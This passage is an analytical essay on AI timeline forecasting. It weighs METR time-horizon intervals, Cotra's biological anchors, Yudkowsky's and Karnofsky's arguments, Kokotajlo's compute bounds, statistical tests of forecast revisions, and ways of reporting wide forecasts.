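Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to almost six working years, a factor of nearly 900. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the top of the interval much less plausible than the calculation alone suggests.

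A forecaster who used that interval as the starting point would have 9.8 doublings of uncertainty. At a steady four months each, they are worth 39 months whatever the requirement is. With acceleration, their value depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Difference between the ends of the interval |
|---|---|
| Steady doubling every 4 months | 39 months |
| Next doubling takes 4 months at any starting horizon, then 10% less each time; 10-year requirement | 24 months |
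| The same, with a 1,200-year requirement | 11 months |
| A doubling takes 4 months at 71 hours, longer below and less above | 33 months |

The third row gives a narrower range than the second, even though its requirement is 120 times larger and far more speculative, because more of the doublings lie on the part of the curve where they take almost no time. The last row ties the doubling time to the horizon, as Lifland advises, and most of the measurement error remains.

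### Giving the curve its own uncertainty

These narrow ranges all come from the assumed curve, not from better knowledge of the requirement or of current AI. A forecaster therefore has to treat the curve as another uncertain input, with probabilities for different shapes and a distribution for how quickly the doubling time shrinks.

The median forecast depends heavily on the weight given to the accelerating curve. Lifland's original weights give that curve 45%, and the three curves together then produce a median wait of about 43 months, just inside the accelerating curve's 45-month limit. This calculation fixes the first doubling at 4.5 months, uses his distribution for the required horizon, and assumes no extra speed-up from AI research. Lowering the accelerating curve's weight to 25% and giving the difference to steady growth moves the median to 65 months, and removing the curve altogether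 moves it to 76. The 20-point reduction therefore adds about 22 months, while multiplying the required horizon by 14,400 within the accelerating curve adds only 13.

Some of the forecasters adjust the model's output afterwards, because the weights can't include curves that nobody has thought of. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model he preferred gave December 2028. His 2026 adjustment was smaller because he considered the new model better tested.

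The uncertainty won't necessarily shrink as evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected to become slightly more confident if the predicted dates stayed the same or moved earlier, but perhaps less confident if they moved later. Computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is still needed would then span more years.

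## What a median date can and cannot tell a reader

Forecasters who suspect that a model contains unknown mistakes often widen its interval but keep its median. The wider interval reflects how large the error could be, but keeping the median assumes that the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. For example, adding "give or take 20" to a builder's estimate of 30 days doesn't correct the estimate if the builder's jobs nearly always overrun.

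People also misread medians as predictions. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 had a median life expectancy of about 30 more years and a 5% chance of dying by 2005, but an insurer would not have predicted that she would die in 2020. One of Cotra's defenders used this comparison against people who treat 2050 as her predicted date. The comparison explains medians fairly, but insurers estimate theirs from records of millions of deaths, and Cotra had no comparable data.

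### Yudkowsky's argument

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* mainly criticises where forecasters centre their estimates. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali has an evolution-based estimate that AI will take 1e43 operations. He accepts that it may contain some unknown error. Since the error could go either way, he concludes that forecasters should widen their intervals and keep them centred on 1e43.

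Yudkowsky replies that the number was never relevant, so there is no reason to centre an interval on it. Brains and AI systems use computation very differently, just as they use energy very differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

He also argues that estimating an irrelevant quantity more carefully doesn't help. If destroying the world takes an IQ of 200, the cleverest people have an IQ of 190, and the required IQ falls by one point every 18 months, the world will be in danger in 15 years. That date would be worthless even if the rate of decline were exactly right, because nobody knows whether 200 is anywhere near the true figure. Averaging estimates from five different methods would still give nonsense.

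Yudkowsky claims that the error has a predictable direction, because researchers keep learning and rarely forget. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to get AI. By 2020, researchers had gradient descent, which trains a network through many small changes that each reduce its errors, and estimates based on it were about 10 orders of magnitude lower. He expected later discoveries to reduce the computation needed further, towards what a single brain uses. On this view, an estimate based on today's methods is probably too high, so the predicted date is probably too late.

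Cotra's model already assumed that algorithms would improve, halving the computation needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky found that rate much too slow. He calculated that, at that rate, the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation, although in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. This is a good objection, and measurements of algorithmic progress since 2020 support it. But a forecaster can accept it by raising the rate and keeping the rest of the model.

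Another character, who represents Open Philanthropy, objects that if Cotra's method would work, the compute it needs is a soft upper bound, meaning an amount that would probably be enough, and more efficient methods can only make the date earlier. But if the method might not work, the true requirement could be higher than her estimate, and it is no longer obvious whether her date is too early or too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He then relies on two separate claims, that the biological estimate is almost uninformative and that his own view of AI implies earlier dates than Cotra's.

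The concession weakens the argument considerably. A forecaster should ignore an irrelevant number, but its irrelevance is no reason to expect an earlier date. Growing knowledge is a reason only if the model underestimates how fast knowledge grows.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also suspected that psychology explained Cotra's date better than biology did. Platt's law, a half-serious generalisation by the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always predict strong AI about thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, exactly thirty years away. Yudkowsky thought the inputs to her model were so loosely constrained that a forecaster could unknowingly adjust them to produce a reasonable-sounding date.

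The law fits past forecasts only roughly. In the dialogue, Moravec chose a date 22 years away in 1988. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also looked 22 years ahead in 2001, when he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power in 2023. Readers of the dialogue checked the law against a collection of published forecasts. One estimated a median of about 35 years for forecasts made since 1994. Another fitted a trend line that implied more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. Leaving out dates after 2100 gave a median of 25 years, but doing so was bound to lower the median.

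A method with fixed inputs can't fit Platt's law for long. If we extend the example forecast's supply line back to 1990, someone using it that year would also have got 2051, which was then 61 years away. In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character says Cotra tried to show in her report that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. If so, the match with Platt's law in 2020 was a coincidence. But a forecaster in 1990 would have had to choose the inputs without knowing what happened next, and might have chosen different ones.

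Recent forecasts have moved away from the law. Cotra's 2022 median was 18 years away, and the compute-based models that Sarma and colleagues reviewed in 2026 give central estimates in the 2030s, at most 13 years away. A bias towards thirty years may have affected the 2020 report, but it can't be strong enough to override new evidence.

### Karnofsky's defence

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous training run on long tasks, as the model assumes. He expected narrow systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He still valued the model because it helped him say which probabilities would be hard to defend.

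| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky based his probability of transformative AI by 2060 on how surprised he would be if it had not arrived. Cotra projected that developers could by then afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on very long tasks, and they would also have had 40 years to solve other problems, so Karnofsky would be mildly surprised. He usually translates mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

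His case for 2100 relies partly on the assumption that developers will be able to afford as much computation as all animals performed over the course of evolution. That assumption is less secure, because the supply of computation doesn't reach that amount by 2100 in the example forecast with limits on growth.

Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Cotra had ignored other routes to AI. Cotra argued in her report that by the time developers can afford the expensive route, someone may well have used it or found a cheaper one. Cheaper routes would make her probabilities too low, especially for distant years. She thought her probabilities for the next few years were probably too high, because developers would also need time to collect data and test the system. She judged that these errors roughly balanced and treated the result as a central estimate. Her use of the model was therefore closer to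 pinpointing than Karnofsky's, so Yudkowsky's objection to the centre applies more strongly to hers.

The ranges in the table are so wide that almost no evidence short of the event itself could contradict them. They do exclude some common opinions, such as near-certainty that it won't happen this century. This was enough for Karnofsky, who mainly wanted to know whether to take the possibility seriously, but it would be of little use to someone choosing between a five-year project and a twenty-year one.

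### Using an anchor as a bound

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra's dates were too late, but he kept her model. He regarded the long-horizon anchor, and probably the medium-horizon one too, as soft upper bounds. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asked readers to imagine that all computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. The largest training runs of the next five years would then have used about 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. He asked how likely it is that someone would have built transformative AI under those conditions.

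The question is how likely a stated amount of compute is to be enough, and answering it requires no estimates about the brain. Kokotajlo thought 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough, and he reported that Cotra put the probability at about 50%. Few readers who answered his poll put it below 80%, but people who read a long post on the subject are not a random sample.

Replying to *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo explained that his argument concerns only the distribution of the training requirement. It doesn't assume that developers will get 12 more OOM soon, and the forecaster still has to compare that distribution with a separate projection of supply. Another reader objected that showing 12 OOM to be enough doesn't establish whether 6 would be. Kokotajlo answered that a forecaster who becomes less confident in requirements above 12 OOM has to move that probability somewhere,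 and should spread it over all the lower requirements.

Two forecasters can agree on the chance that 12 extra OOM are enough and still have median dates eight years apart. Suppose the first starts with a log-uniform distribution from 0 to 24 extra OOM, which gives a 50% chance that 12 are enough. If Kokotajlo's examples raise that chance to 80%, and the forecaster raises everything below 12 OOM in proportion, the chance that 6 are enough rises from 25% to 40%. At the example's growth rate of 0.39 OOM a year, the median date moves from 2051 to 2039. If the second forecaster starts with the example's bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the same revision moves the median only to 2047.

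A forecaster can use any anchor in this way:

1. State an amount of computation, the methods available and the time allowed for experiments, such as 1e35 FLOP with 2020 methods and five years.
2. Estimate the probability that this would be enough. Include the chance that the methods would fail however much computation they had.
3. Repeat this for several amounts. The probability can't fall as the amount rises.
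4. Work out when developers could afford each amount.
5. Adjust separately for cheaper methods, which could bring the date forward, and for obstacles other than computation, which could delay it.

A forecast may not include a median. If a forecaster is willing to say only that 1e28 FLOP has a 10% chance of being enough and 1e38 FLOP has an 80% chance, the probability in the example is 10% by 2033 and 80% by 2058. The median could be almost anywhere between those dates.

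The bounds still depend on judgement. One critic of the 12 OOM question complained that you can't tell from a number like 1e35 what a system would be able to do. Kokotajlo accepted that performance might stop improving at some scale, as it arguably had for LSTMs, an older type of network. If it did, even an enormous amount of computation might not be enough.

### What has happened since

Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. That now looks wrong. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from more computation, the relationship between computation and performance has mostly held, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by 2026.

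Around 2024, developers made one large change when they began to let models do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander doesn't think this was the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. One of his critics thinks it was, because it sped up progress in a way that Cotra's model didn't measure, but admits that it felt less like a new paradigm than the switch to transformers did. The change also means that nobody has tested the narrowest form of Yudkowsky's claim, since developers didn't simply scale up GPT-3 and leave its training unchanged.

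His prediction about the direction of Cotra's error has done better. He expected AI to arrive sooner than she did, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better first. Forecasts have moved much earlier, so far because of deep learning. Faster algorithmic progress also fits his point that knowledge reduces the computation needed, though he expected the largest reductions to come from completely different methods.

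The evidence also weakens the comparison with watts. Karnofsky had answered that he would take a power-based forecast seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption. AI has improved systematically as it used more computation, so computation meets the first condition well. But that doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much computation is needed. Forecasters could have predicted that larger training runs would produce better systems without using any biological figures.

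Nobody has built transformative AI, so no one can yet say which anchor was closest, or whether any was close. Yudkowsky also predicted that if AI takes until 2040, developers will reach it by a route that nobody in 2021 knew how to take, and that can't be checked yet either. Arrival before 2036 would be only moderate evidence against Cotra's original forecast, which gave it 15%. Someone who had given it 40% would have assigned the outcome 2.7 times as much probability, a clear advantage but far from decisive. Yudkowsky can't claim that advantage, because in 2021 he declined to give a median or any probabilities by year, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

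### Testing a revised forecast

People often treat a large revision as a sign that the original forecast was careless. One way to check is to ask whether the forecaster could have predicted the direction of the revision. A coherent forecaster can't expect to revise a probability in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to raise it later should raise it now. Yudkowsky uses this principle against biological anchors. He thinks learning almost any detail of how brains and AI systems use computation would make people trust the comparison between them less, so they should already trust it less.

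In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned the principle into a statistical test. Let p be today's probability of an event and q the probability after some new evidence. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster,

average of (q − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

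The left side is the expected squared change in the probability, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Both equal the average of q² minus p², because the average of q has to be p. Someone who keeps making large revisions should therefore become more certain over time. If they don't, they are probably overreacting to news.

The test requires the probability of one event by one fixed date, because even a coherent forecaster can expect their median to move in one direction on average. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI arrives in 2040 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2100. Their median is 2040. When they learn which date is right, the median will either stay at 2040 or move to 2100, so they should expect it to increase by 24 years on average.

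In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra updated her 2020 probabilities. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, and her probability of it by 2050 from about 50% to 60%.

| Event | 2020 | 2022 | Squared change | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

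The equation is about averages, so a single revision can't fail it in any meaningful way, even one like Cotra's for 2036, where she changed her probability a lot and became less certain. For a revision from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty always equals (q − p)(1 − 2p). If p is below 50%, the sign of this result shows only whether the forecaster raised the probability (positive) or lowered it (negative), however good the reasons. If p is exactly 50%, the result is always zero, which is why the two figures for 2050 match.

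The size of the revision, from 15% to 35%, wasn't suspicious either. A coherent forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, because 35% of 43% is 15%. The revision requires evidence about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. This arithmetic can't establish whether the events of 2020 to 2022 were evidence that strong, which is a question about AI.

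A long series of revisions would be more informative. If a coherent forecaster starts at 15%, the squared changes in their probability should add up to about 0.13 on average by the time the outcome is known. A forecaster who went from 15% to 35% and back twice would already have reached 0.16 and be no more certain than at the start. That would suggest the forecasts are incoherent, but a coherent forecaster could occasionally reach the same total by chance, so the test works best on many questions at once.

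Frequent reports can also make a reasonable forecaster look incoherent. Cotra wrote that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days, or if someone had asked the question differently. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, this adds 0.005 to the average squared change, or 0.12 over 24 monthly revisions, which is almost as much as the expected total. Her later estimates can't simply extend the series, because at least one of them, with a median of 2031 or 2032, was for a considerably weaker milestone than transformative AI.

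### Ways to report a wide forecast

Reporting only the median of a forecast like Cotra's leaves out the chance of an early arrival, which can differ greatly between forecasts with the same median. A median also means little without an exact definition of the event. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These events sound similar, but their medians are 69 years apart. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

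Probabilities for several years show how wide a forecast is and make it easier to find odd assumptions that can't be found from the median alone. Cotra's 2022 update gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A reader noticed that the probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only 1 a year over the following decade. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would have just a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, which the reader thought much too low.

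But a full table of probabilities can also make a weak model look stronger. Yudkowsky complained that a long report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty leads readers to trust its conclusion more. He thought the honest conclusion was that the uncertainty was large enough to throw the model away. This risk is mostly a reason to state which probabilities come from data and which from judgement, as Cotra often did.

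Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, recommend using forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The researchers point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They suggest that governments also plan for advanced AI arriving early, and choose in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

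Scenarios are useful when the same preparation would help across a wide range of dates. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend, because a government can't prepare fully for every plausible scenario and has to compare them. Even if planners refuse to give probabilities, their budget will imply some. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the dates would change under different policies. These could help with spending decisions, but they are harder to produce than a single date, which is already difficult to predict with these models.

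Some forecasters would publish no number. The analyst who refused to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars explained why in the report's introduction, then gave readers a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. Refusing when reasonable assumptions give answers more than 3 orders of magnitude apart is sensible if those answers are for the quantity readers will use. If growth is steady, a training requirement that uncertain can still give a useful date. In the version with limits on growth, after 2070 the same 3 orders of magnitude would span more than two centuries, and a precise date that far ahead would be misleading.

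Publishing nothing has its own drawback, because readers will fall back on what they already believed, usually that nothing unusual will happen soon. Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for when people notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that they needn't worry, even though the event could come earlier than forecast. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that many forecasters held by 2026.

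Humbali makes a more mathematical version of the same mistake. He argues that someone who expects AI soon has concentrated probability in a few years, so admitting more uncertainty should spread it out and move the median later. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely spread out, but it implies about a 99% chance of no human-level AI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. Moving some probability from the years around 2050 to the next few years can also make a forecast both wider and earlier.
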